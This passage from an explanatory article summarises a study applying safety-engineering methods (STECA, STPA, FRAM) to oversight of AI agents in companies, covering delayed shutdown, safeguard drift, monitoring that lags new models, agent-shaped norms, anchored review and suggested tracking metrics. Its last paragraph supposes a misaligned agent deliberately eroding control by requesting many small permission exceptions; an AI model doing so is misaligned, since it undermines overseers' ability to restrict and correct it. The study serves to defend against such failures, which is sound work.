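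STECA found that public documents describe control mechanisms better than they describe who is in charge of them. The documents don't name who maintains the policy on what the agent may access, who assesses catastrophic risk, who can pause or restrict a model, or who reports incidents to the regulator. They name someone who can authorise a model's temporary use before an audit is complete, but no one who can narrow its use.

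STPA treats safety as a problem of giving the right orders at the right time. For each order, such as stopping an agent, the analyst considers what happens if it is not given, is given unnecessarily, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or not long enough. The analysis produced about 250 scenarios, grouped into 35 types. In one, the safety team correctly decides to stop an agent, but the company's approval procedure takes so long that the harm is already done. An attack graph that listed "the safety team can stop the agent" as a fact would not show this delay.

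FRAM describes work as a set of connected activities and asks what happens when several of them vary within acceptable limits at the same time. It produced four patterns:

- **Drift.** Exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the volume of work outgrows the reviewers. The same pressures act on every safeguard, so all of them weaken together.
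- **A new model.** The agent's abilities change overnight, while the monitoring is still set for its predecessor.
- **Saturation.** The agent writes more and more of the code, tests and documentation that people use to judge what normal work looks like, and its biases become part of the standard.
- **Anchored review.** Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code and tend to confirm it.

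Drift is also a reason to doubt that safeguards are independent. A company's safeguards might rarely fail together at first, but do so more often after a year of small, sensible adjustments.

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies track, over time, measures such as the share of agent activity under monitoring, the time from an alert to an intervention, the volume of agents' changes relative to reviewers' capacity, and the number and age of exceptions to permissions. A company could then define a gradual harm as a specific condition, such as "reviewers properly check less than half of the changes", and set a limit before reaching it. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but the company may never see an obvious breaking point.

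#### What the safety methods leave out

The results depend on the analysts' judgement. Carlucci and colleagues say that others could draw different system boundaries and find different hazards from the same documents. They also used language models to propose scenarios and patterns, and they warn that this may have skewed which ones they considered.

The researchers worked from public documents, so an owner missing from their analysis may exist inside a real company. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but the researchers had only descriptions of how people are supposed to work. Nobody has yet confirmed that the four patterns occur in practice. The researchers did not rank their findings because they had no data on how often each problem occurs or how much damage it does, so a company that took up the whole list would have to decide where to start.

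FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, whereas an attack graph assumes that the attacker will take every available step. A misaligned agent could violate FRAM's assumption by deliberately encouraging drift, for instance by repeatedly requesting small, reasonable exceptions to its permissions. An attack graph would show each permission once the company had granted it, but not the gradual loss of attention that led people to agree.
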